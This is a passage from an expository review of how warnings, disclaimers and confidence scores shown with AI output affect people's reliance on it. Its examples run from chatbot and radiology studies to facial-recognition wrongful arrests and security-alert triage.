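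The explanation also fits poorly with the disclaimer's success on the logic questions, since participants answered only 36% of them correctly before seeing the advice. It might still hold if checking need only be possible, because everything needed to solve a logic question is on the page, but then the color task should have produced the strongest effect. Warnings on headlines and images also lowered belief even though most readers could not quickly check those items, presumably because the warnings supplied new information about the item itself.

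A general warning may therefore help only if answers are easy to check, but easy checking may not be enough, since people still have to work out which answers to check. None of the experiments described here varied both the warning and the difficulty of checking in the same study, which would be needed to settle the question.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) reviews how people respond when a chatbot gives them plausible but false information. It reaches a compatible conclusion. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed, and features that made answers easier to check did better. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or visibly contradicted themselves. Explanations, however, could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, as they did for laypeople judging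 skin images.

Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail also looked promising. In one study in the review, such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A similar note for Vicente and Matute's participants would have said that the AI tends to err when the colors are nearly balanced, which would have directed their attention to a third of the 60 samples.

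Blanchard and colleagues also point out how little researchers know about why warnings fail. They distinguish being skeptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in their summary table looked at reliance, but only six looked at checking and two at skepticism. When a warning has no effect, it is therefore usually unclear whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check the answer, or checked and missed the error. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), reporting on the review, recommends logs and human reviewers for high-stakes uses. Both may well be good ideas, but the studies in the review's table tested how users react to AI answers, not whether logs reduce harm.

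### Warnings that people see every day

Participants in these experiments saw each warning for only a few minutes, while someone who uses a chatbot at work may see the same one thousands of times. Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, Bo and colleagues attached theirs to four answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues displayed theirs as a banner during a single conversation.

Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect with repetition, as alarms do, and suggest that it may work best on new or occasional users. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also notes that identical disclaimers appear under many kinds of answer and that readers may stop noticing them. These are plausible predictions, not measurements of how fast the effect fades.

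Even if people keep reading a warning, their experience with the AI could undermine it. Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues argue in *Warning* that useful warnings can backfire when the behavior they discourage is usually rewarding, such as texting while driving. Warnings can draw attention to the behavior, and people who learn from experience tend to give too little weight to rare bad outcomes.

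Accepting a chatbot's answer unchecked is similar, because it saves time and usually turns out fine. If 2% of answers are wrong, a user who reads 50 of them has about a 36% chance of getting no wrong ones. A user who doesn't check may also miss the errors that do occur, and so conclude that the warning was exaggerated.

Vicente and Matute's results are mixed on whether people become less careful within a quarter of an hour. In Experiment 1, students who had not been warned followed the AI's wrong advice more often as the task went on, while those who had read that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong stayed about as careful as they began. In Experiment 3, errors rose from the first half to the second among people using the AI, and the warning did not clearly prevent the increase. Experiment 2 found no significant change over time.

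A company could measure habituation to the warning by turning it on for different users at different times. On day 100, users seeing the warning for the first time will have used the AI for as long as those who have seen it every day. If the first group catches more planted errors, repetition has weakened the warning's effect on the second. Without this comparison, the company can't tell whether users are paying less attention to the warning or have come to trust the AI more, perhaps with good reason. Research on alert fatigue has the same problem.

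### Fewer disclaimers in chatbots' medical answers

Medical disclaimers became rarer in chatbot answers while researchers were testing them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. Statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025.

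The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline continues in later years, which include models from several companies. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions (2.5%), where a wrong answer can be dangerous. The researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they would not have counted permanent notices on the companies' websites.

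Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. One of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Even if the other three had included none, the average across the four would be about 10%.

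The decline also depends on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues excluded advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) included it and found that 97% of 908 answers from four chatbots in July 2025 advised the user to consult a medical professional. The questions also differed. Reis used only messages from people with undiagnosed symptoms, who have more reason to see a doctor than someone asking what a lab result means.

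These experiments suggest that removing the standard disclaimer about not being a doctor may have made little difference to users' decisions. Its removal may not have weakened companies' legal protection much either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

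Advice to see a doctor at least gives users something they can do. All four chatbots that Reis tested also gave this advice more strongly when the symptoms were more urgent, so users could learn something about their own case from it, which they could not from a fixed disclaimer. Reis studied only the chatbots' answers, so it is unknown whether people who were advised more strongly to see a doctor were more likely to see one.

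## Confidence scores shown beside an AI answer

A confidence score, such as "85%" or "low confidence", indicates how likely an AI answer is to be right. Unlike a fixed disclaimer, it changes from case to case, so in principle a reader could accept the high-scoring answers and check the rest. Whether this works depends on how accurate the scores are and what the reader can do about a low one.

### Calibrated scores that don't separate right from wrong

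Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Suppose an AI gives 200 answers, half with a score of 90% and half with a score of 60%. The scores are calibrated if 90 answers in the first group and 60 in the second are right. The second group then contains 40 of the 50 errors, so a reviewer with time to check only 100 answers can find most of the errors by checking that group.

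Now suppose the AI gives all 200 answers a confidence score of 75%. These scores are calibrated too, since 150 of the 200 are right, but they don't show which answers to doubt. A reviewer who checks 100 at random will come across only about 25 errors.

Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the answers perfectly. In the example, marking every answer 75% gives 0.5, and marking some answers 90% and the rest 60% gives 0.70.

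The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It would still be 0.70 if the AI had marked the two halves 99% and 95%, even though those scores would greatly overstate its accuracy. Developers therefore also need to check calibration. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) adds a more practical test, which sends low-scoring diagnoses to a clinician and measures how accurate the rest are. In the example, sending the 60% answers for review would leave half the answers unreviewed, and 90% of those would be right.

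### Chest X-ray advice with high and low scores

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each reviewed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right three-quarters of the time. Every suggestion had a confidence score, either high (80–94%) or low (65–79%), and one of two kinds of explanation. A "local" explanation put a box around the suspicious area, while a "global" explanation showed a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis for comparison.

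The table shows how often physicians made the right diagnosis. The last column combines the other two, weighted for three right suggestions to every wrong one.

| Explanation | Advice right | Advice wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box (local) | 92.8% | 23.6% | 75.5% |
| Comparison image (global) | 85.3% | 26.1% | 70.5% |
| Someone who copies every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Physicians were right on only about a quarter of the X-rays with wrong advice. Overall, those who saw boxes did about as well as someone copying the AI, and those who saw comparison images did worse. The box's advantage was statistically significant when the advice was right, but the small difference when it was wrong could be due to chance.

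The score's effect on accuracy depended on the type of explanation and the reader's specialty. When the advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists did better with a box than with a comparison image only if the score was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists found a box with a high score especially persuasive, and that radiologists were especially skeptical of a comparison image with a low score, even though the advice was right. The pattern was only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.04), and the results for wrong advice were inconclusive.

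The score had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their own diagnoses. The explanations had clearer effects. The researchers measured how quickly physicians came to agree or disagree with the AI, which they called simple trust. Physicians accepted advice faster when it came with a box than with a comparison image, whether the advice was right or wrong. For right advice, they took about 19 seconds with a box and 23 seconds with a comparison image, and the times for wrong advice were similar.

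The experiment could not test whether accurate scores help, because the researchers assigned the scores at random. A wrong suggestion was as likely as a right one to be marked 90%, so even a physician who studied the scores closely could not have used them to find the errors. Every suggestion had a score, so the experiment also could not compare scored advice with unscored advice. High scores came with more precise boxes and more typical comparison images, so some of the scores' apparent effect may have come from the better explanations.

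### Scores that readers ignore or find reassuring

Even the "low" scores in that experiment meant the suggestion was probably right. A reader can take a score of 70% as an endorsement or, since three in ten such answers are wrong, as a warning.

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. Showing them the AI's uncertainty raised their trust in the outlines from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among residents, from 2.8 to 3.7. The trust ratings and review times alone don't show whether the physicians sensibly concentrated on the doubtful areas or took the display as reassurance that the rest needed no checking.

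Scores can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI was right made less difference (5.8 and 5.7). So if the scores are unreliable, a reader may feel sure about the wrong cases and not check them.

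Other readers pay the score little attention. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores barely affected trust. The model's stated overall accuracy and its performance on the cases people had seen mattered more. Some radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* considered confidence levels essential, but one was "mainly interested in the heatmap", the colored overlay showing where the AI suspects a problem.

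Readers who do use a score may misunderstand it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each misunderstanding is, but believing that the AI has already checked an answer can lead directly to over-reliance.

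### When the reader knows no more than the AI

A reader can understand an accurate confidence score, act on it sensibly, and still not make better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose whether to use the AI's instead. Some saw a calibrated score showing how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people.

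When people saw the AI's confidence score, they switched to its prediction much more readily if the score was above 80%. When they didn't see the score, they relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence. Showing the score therefore brought people's trust closer to the AI's actual reliability, but it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their final predictions.

The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. People were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. People had no better answer of their own when the AI's score was low. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the AI already, so there were few answers to change.

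A low confidence score is a reason to look harder at the AI's answer, but not always a reason to reject it. When a reviewer and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and whichever is right more often across a group of cases is also right in more of their disagreements in that group. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of its low-scoring cases. A reviewer who is right on 55% of those cases should still follow the AI, unless something else about the case suggests that the AI is wrong. A reviewer who is right on 70% of them should usually keep their own answer.

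Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them that the AI lacked information about marital status, which the participants could see. This made no clear difference, perhaps because the AI was nearly as accurate without that information (83%) as with it (84%). Each version of the experiment had only nine participants, so the study could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

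Radiologists have a lot of their own knowledge to contribute, but they may combine it badly with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment.

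To see why independence matters, suppose a radiologist starts with no view either way, then estimates from the X-ray a 70% chance of pneumonia. The AI also gives 70%. If the two estimates were independent, together they would justify about 84%. But if both come from the same faint shadow, the AI's number adds very little, and the radiologist should stay close to 70%.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed data on 227 radiologists from this experiment. AI help raised their accuracy, measured as agreement with an expert panel, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose own confidence was better calibrated gained more, by 0.49 percentage points for each standard deviation of calibration. This makes sense because people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to defer. But the finding is a correlation, and it was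 not significant with a more detailed measure of calibration (p = 0.24).

Some experts underuse a model's score when they are unsure of their own judgment. In *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors*, two radiologists were right on 61% of the readings they were unsure about, while a model was right on 76% of the same readings. When the radiologists also saw the model's score, their accuracy on unsure readings was only 63%. The study had two radiologists and about 50 such readings, so the difference between their accuracy and the model's could be due to chance.

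### Numbers, words and "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can express uncertainty in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were correct. For some participants, half the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while others saw an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

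| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person phrase significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. By a very rough estimate, based on the AI being right half the time, agreement with its wrong answers fell from 67% to 52%, while agreement with its right answers stayed at 95% or higher. The impersonal phrase had weaker effects that could be due to chance. However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two phrasings, so the evidence that the first person works better is not strong.

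Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers got the phrase, so it didn't indicate which were wrong. It seems to have worked by prompting people to check. With the first-person version, participants searched the internet for 34% of the answers that had the phrase and 23% of those that didn't. Their accuracy was about the same on both, which suggests that the phrase made them more careful in general. Even so, they did no better than people without the AI. The AI was also wrong half the time, which made it easy to improve on its answers by looking elsewhere.

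Participants who saw the first-person phrase were less inclined to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid such wording. Training may also discourage it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the human ratings used to train language models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

Warren and colleagues compared numbers with words by showing 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, math or medicine. Some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), some a label of high or low confidence, and some a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". High confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and the researchers found no sign that percentages had more effect than words. Readers still rated answers marked as low-confidence closer to "completely accurate" than to "completely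 inaccurate".

Participants gave percentages the lowest trust ratings and confidence labels the highest, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The differences were small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, since half the experiment involved wrong answers. Participants only rated the chatbot and made no decisions based on its answer, so the experiment can't show which format leads to better decisions.

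### Scores that are too high or too low

Most people don't notice when confidence scores are miscalibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

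| Average score | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Scores that were ten points too high removed about 39% of the benefit of having the AI, and scores that were ten points too low removed about 45%. People followed too much wrong advice when the scores were too high and rejected too much correct advice when they were too low. Even after a practice phase, only 29% of people shown the low scores and 26% of those shown the high ones recognized the problem.

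In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the scores were too high or too low and whether each practice answer was right. About three-quarters then recognized the miscalibration. But participants also trusted the AI's answers less, and they rejected more of its correct advice when its scores were too high. Their final results did not significantly improve. A warning about a score can therefore have much the same drawback as a uniform discount. The developer should instead correct the scores before anyone sees them, which requires comparing them with known outcomes.

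Miscalibration is a particular concern with language models. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, 47% of the confident answers were wrong on average. Those models are old, so the figure may not apply to current ones.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a study in which presenting an AI as more confident than it was improved people's accuracy. This is plausible where people underuse good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but seeing its answers raised their accuracy only from 37.0% to 49.8%. Stronger encouragement to follow those answers might have helped. But Li and colleagues found that inflated scores also make people more likely to follow wrong advice, so a developer would have to know in advance whether its users relied on the AI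 too little or too much.

### When scores have helped

In some experiments, confidence scores helped people as intended. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence led people to follow its correct suggestions more and its incorrect ones less. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which adding confidence scores to AI help made diagnoses more accurate. These results show that people can use scores well, at least when the scores are informative and the people have knowledge of their own.

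In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less, and took longer when its confidence was low. The extra time is useful if most low-scoring answers are wrong and the clinician has something else to examine.

Clinicians may benefit more from a score if they also get material to check it against. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested explanations of why a model was uncertain about images of blood cells, and concluded that scores alone were not enough to prevent overconfidence in its predictions. Only five medical experts took part. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) gave clinicians X-rays with the same label as the AI's suggestion, so they could judge whether the new image matched. The clinicians'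 accuracy rose, particularly among radiologists who were unsure of their decision.

Another option is to use the score without showing it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes withholding suggestions below a confidence threshold, so that clinicians see fewer but more reliable ones and don't have to interpret a number. In the example of 200 answers, showing only those marked 90% would remove 40 of the 50 wrong answers, along with 60 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the clinician would do on those 100 cases without the AI. The clinician would also need to know when the AI had withheld a suggestion, or they might assume it had found nothing wrong.

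## Facial recognition reports marked as investigative leads only

Most US police departments that use facial recognition treat a match only as an investigative lead, not as probable cause for an arrest, according to a 2023 article by Clare Garvie for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

An officer submits a photo of an unknown person to facial recognition software, which compares it with a database of images such as mugshots or driver's license photos. The software returns a list of similar faces, usually ranked and sometimes hundreds long. Someone then has to decide which of them, if any, is the person in the photo. If that person is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else.

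### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a store. This was the first publicly known US arrest to result from a false facial recognition match, according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Software Finally Gets Around To Getting An Innocent Person Arrested*, which draws on New York Times reporting.

The police had a blurry still from the store's security camera. Five months after the theft, an image examiner for the Michigan State Police ran it through a system that used algorithms from two companies. The system would have shown her a row of candidates from each algorithm, with confidence scores. Williams's driver's license photo was among the candidates.

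She picked Williams out of hundreds of photos, according to the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). In a 2023 deposition, she said she had "loved" details such as the thickness of his lips and the growth pattern of his facial hair. The ranking of candidates may also sway the person choosing. In a 2012 study cited by the Post, fingerprint examiners were more likely to falsely match prints at the top of a computer's list.

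The examiner sent Williams's photo to the Detroit police in an "Investigative Lead Report". The report stated in bold capitals at the top that it was "not a positive identification" and "not probable cause for arrest". According to Garvie, the standard wording adds that officers need to investigate further to develop probable cause.

Detectives put Williams's photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a loss-prevention worker for the store. She had seen only a video of the theft, but she picked Williams. Police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. After viewing the video again with Williams in the room, one officer "guessed the computer got it wrong", but police took several more hours to release Williams on bond.

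Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks later. At the time of the theft, Williams was commuting home and had posted a video to Instagram, which investigators had never checked.

### How the warning dropped out

According to Techdirt, the State Police maintained that the investigators had done nothing wrong because they had also shown Williams's photo to the store's employee. They had complied with the label's literal wording, since a lineup is a form of further investigation and the label didn't specify what kind would be enough.

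The warning also appeared only on the report. Once the employee had picked Williams, the police had a witness identification with no warning that software had selected his face.

In other cases, police were not even told that software was involved. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland. A bank investigator told police in one county that she had been identified "using facial recognition software", but told police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Police in those two counties might reasonably have assumed that a person had recognized her.

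Each person in the chain can also leave the checking to someone else. A Michigan State Police spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the state relies on investigators to corroborate the leads it sends them. In Detroit, the investigators relied on a witness whose choice depended on the lead.

### Why a lineup adds so little

In a photo lineup, police surround the suspect's picture with "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness has no particular reason to choose him. But facial recognition selects people because they look like the culprit. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police may in effect "trick" a witness into picking someone found this way.

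An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty, and a witness would pick him 60% of the time if he is. If police found him through a tip, the witness might pick him only 10% of the time if he is innocent. Being picked then raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 86%. If software found him because of his face, the witness might pick him 50% of the time even if he is innocent, and being picked raises the chance of guilt only to 55%.

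Robert Williams's lineup was probably even weaker evidence, because the employee knew the thief only from the store's video, the same footage that supplied the image for the software's search.

Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups tainted in this way. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the two photos, and Yu and Wessler argue that the match influenced officers just as it did witnesses. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face would have been more useful, and some was easy to find. One man arrested in New York was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and a woman arrested in Detroit was eight months pregnant.

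A badly run lineup can add further errors. The Washington Post describes how police near St. Louis came to charge Christopher Gatlin with assaulting a security guard. The local policy called facial recognition results "nonscientific" and warned officers not to base any decision solely on them. The guard had a brain injury from the attack and remembered little of it. He first pointed to another man's photo, but a detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint, which said merely that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the case.

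### Counting the failures

The Post also investigated how often police departments make arrests on facial recognition matches alone. It found 75 departments that used facial recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of those departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

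These figures count departments, so they don't mean that two-thirds of arrests lacked other evidence. An arrest that breaks the rules can still be of the right person. In Florence, Kentucky, the Post found four arrests without independent corroboration. One of the four people pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still pending.

The ACLU had counted 15 people wrongfully arrested in cases involving facial recognition by June 10, 2026 (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The true number is almost certainly higher, because police rarely disclose that they have used the technology.

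The known cases show that the label can fail, but not how often. One Florida system alone handled about 8,000 searches a month in 2016, according to NACDL, but the number of wrongful arrests per search is not the label's failure rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many false matches reached detectives and how many of those the detectives pursued without proper checks. The label's successes are much harder to see than its failures because no arrest or lawsuit follows when a detective investigates a false match and drops it.

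Police do sometimes gather plenty of other evidence. The Post cites the investigation into the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, in which federal agents also used phone location data and social media posts. It is unclear whether a label contributed to this, since investigators in such a prominent case had good reason to be thorough anyway.

In a 2024 article, Wessler calls the warnings "woefully inadequate" but acknowledges that nobody knows why they fail. He suggests possible reasons including trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases and a lack of consequences. Better wording might help with trust in computers, but probably not with the pressure or the lack of consequences.

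### Robert Dillon's lawsuit

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges that October, and Dillon sued in June 2026.

In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on July 13, he alleges that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search using an officer's photos of a screen showing the surveillance footage, or images of similar quality. The sergeant then emailed the result to the lead investigator in Jacksonville Beach, whose notes describe "a 93% match on facial features".

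Dillon's lawyers believe the email didn't warn that the result was only a lead or mention any other candidates. If so, the investigator may have received the result without a label, even though his own department's policy described such results as "strictly investigative leads".

According to the complaint, scores like the 93% measure how similar the software rates two faces, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Even if only one stranger's photo in a million would score 93% or more against the image from the McDonald's, a database of 38.5 million photos, about the size of Florida's main system in 2022, would contain nearly 40 such photos.

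The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from a lineup and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had earlier told police that the suspect was a regular customer, which was unlikely given where Dillon lived. License plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. The complaint alleges that the investigator left the manager's earlier statement, the plate reader results, and Dillon's denial out of the warrant application, and presented the match and the lineup as if they were separate evidence.

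The police dispute that they relied on facial recognition alone. They say two witnesses picked out Dillon's photo, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025), but the complaint describes only one. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the original version of the lawsuit, quotes the Jacksonville Beach police as saying that the decision to issue a warrant lay solely with the State Attorney's Office. It also quotes the Jacksonville sheriff, who said he would "probably kick you out of my office" for offering a facial recognition hit as probable cause.

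The original complaint also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs the system that Dillon's lawyers then believed the sergeant had used. *Man sues law enforcement* (Hipos and Yu, 2026) quotes the office's response that results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. The office said any liability rested solely with the officer who treated a result as probable cause. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office also said its agreement with Jacksonville Beach required the city to have its officers trained before they used the system, and it blamed "a people problem". The amended complaint no longer lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant or specifies which system the sergeant used.

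The Pinellas response shows that an advisory label can help an agency defend itself even when the label did not prevent an arrest. Dillon's lawyers object that the Jacksonville Beach policy required officers to make their "own identity determination" without explaining how, and argue that an officer could reasonably think a lineup was enough.

### Detroit's rule

Detroit's policy once had the same weakness. From September 2019, it warned in capitals that a result was not a positive identification and told officers to investigate further. In February 2023, police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant, after another false match and another lineup. According to Wessler, Detroit's police chief then acknowledged that going straight from a match to a lineup could taint the lineup.

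In 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams for $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules on facial recognition. Officers now need independent evidence before they seek a warrant for someone identified through the technology, and a match followed by a lineup is not enough. Indiana has passed a similar law.

The new rule is easier to enforce because it specifies which evidence is insufficient. A supervisor or prosecutor can read a warrant request and see whether it rests on anything besides a match and a lineup, but would struggle to tell whether a detective had treated the match only as a lead. The rule could still fail if detectives did not mention facial recognition in their requests or offered very weak evidence as corroboration.

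Courts may also give the older wording more force. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on a lawsuit over a 2024 arrest in Florence. The complaint says that department policy already treated matches only as leads. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from paying damages. The detective denies wrongdoing.

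Yu and Wessler describe Detroit's rule but give no figures on its effect. All three Detroit arrests on their April 2026 list took place before the settlement, which is mildly encouraging, but a wrongful arrest from 2025 might not be known yet. Gatlin's took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five.

To measure the rule's effect, Detroit would need to record every facial recognition lead, what officers did to check it and whether it proved right. It would also need to count the correct leads that officers had to drop for lack of other evidence, because a rule that prevents wrongful arrests may also let some guilty people go.

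## AI assistants for alert triage in security operations

Security operations centers already keep records similar to those Detroit would have to start keeping on how its officers check facial recognition leads. A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Its detection software raises alerts all day, and each alert becomes a ticket that an analyst closes with a written report on the evidence. The tickets show what analysts did with a machine's findings, but often not whether the analysts were right.

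### Closing or escalating an alert

Triage is the first review of an alert. Suppose an alert flags a connection from a computer on the network to a suspicious outside address. The analyst checks the address's reputation, identifies the computer and its owner, and then either closes the ticket as harmless or escalates it for further investigation.

Closing an alert about a real attack leaves the attacker inside the network, while escalating a harmless event usually just wastes some of a colleague's time. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One pointed out that wrongly locking an account does little harm because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another warned that a false alarm can disrupt the business if it leads someone to isolate a critical server. Most thought AI tools should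 risk false alarms rather than missed attacks. That makes sense for any single alert, but more false alarms also make real attacks harder to find.

### Why most flags are false

Attacks are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag harmless events. As an invented example, suppose 1 event in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 80% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. This is what happens to 100,000 events:

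| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 flags are real, or about 1.6%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every attack could wrongly flag only one in 100,000 harmless records. The false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. In the earlier example with 100 attacks, catching all of them would raise the share of flags that were real to only 2.0%, but cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 13.8%.

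An analyst who has learned that there are about 62 false flags for every real one will expect the next flag to be false too, whatever its label. Putting the word "unconfirmed" on every flag adds no information. If the detector instead marked half of the real flags and 1% of the false ones "critical", about 44% of the critical flags would be real, and the analyst would have good reason to look at those first.

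Axelsson believed that a low share of real alarms would quickly "teach" security staff to ignore every alarm, even if they had time to investigate each one. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can lower people's trust in an alarm system, slow their responses and make them less likely to respond at all. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect, and it resembles alert fatigue in hospitals.

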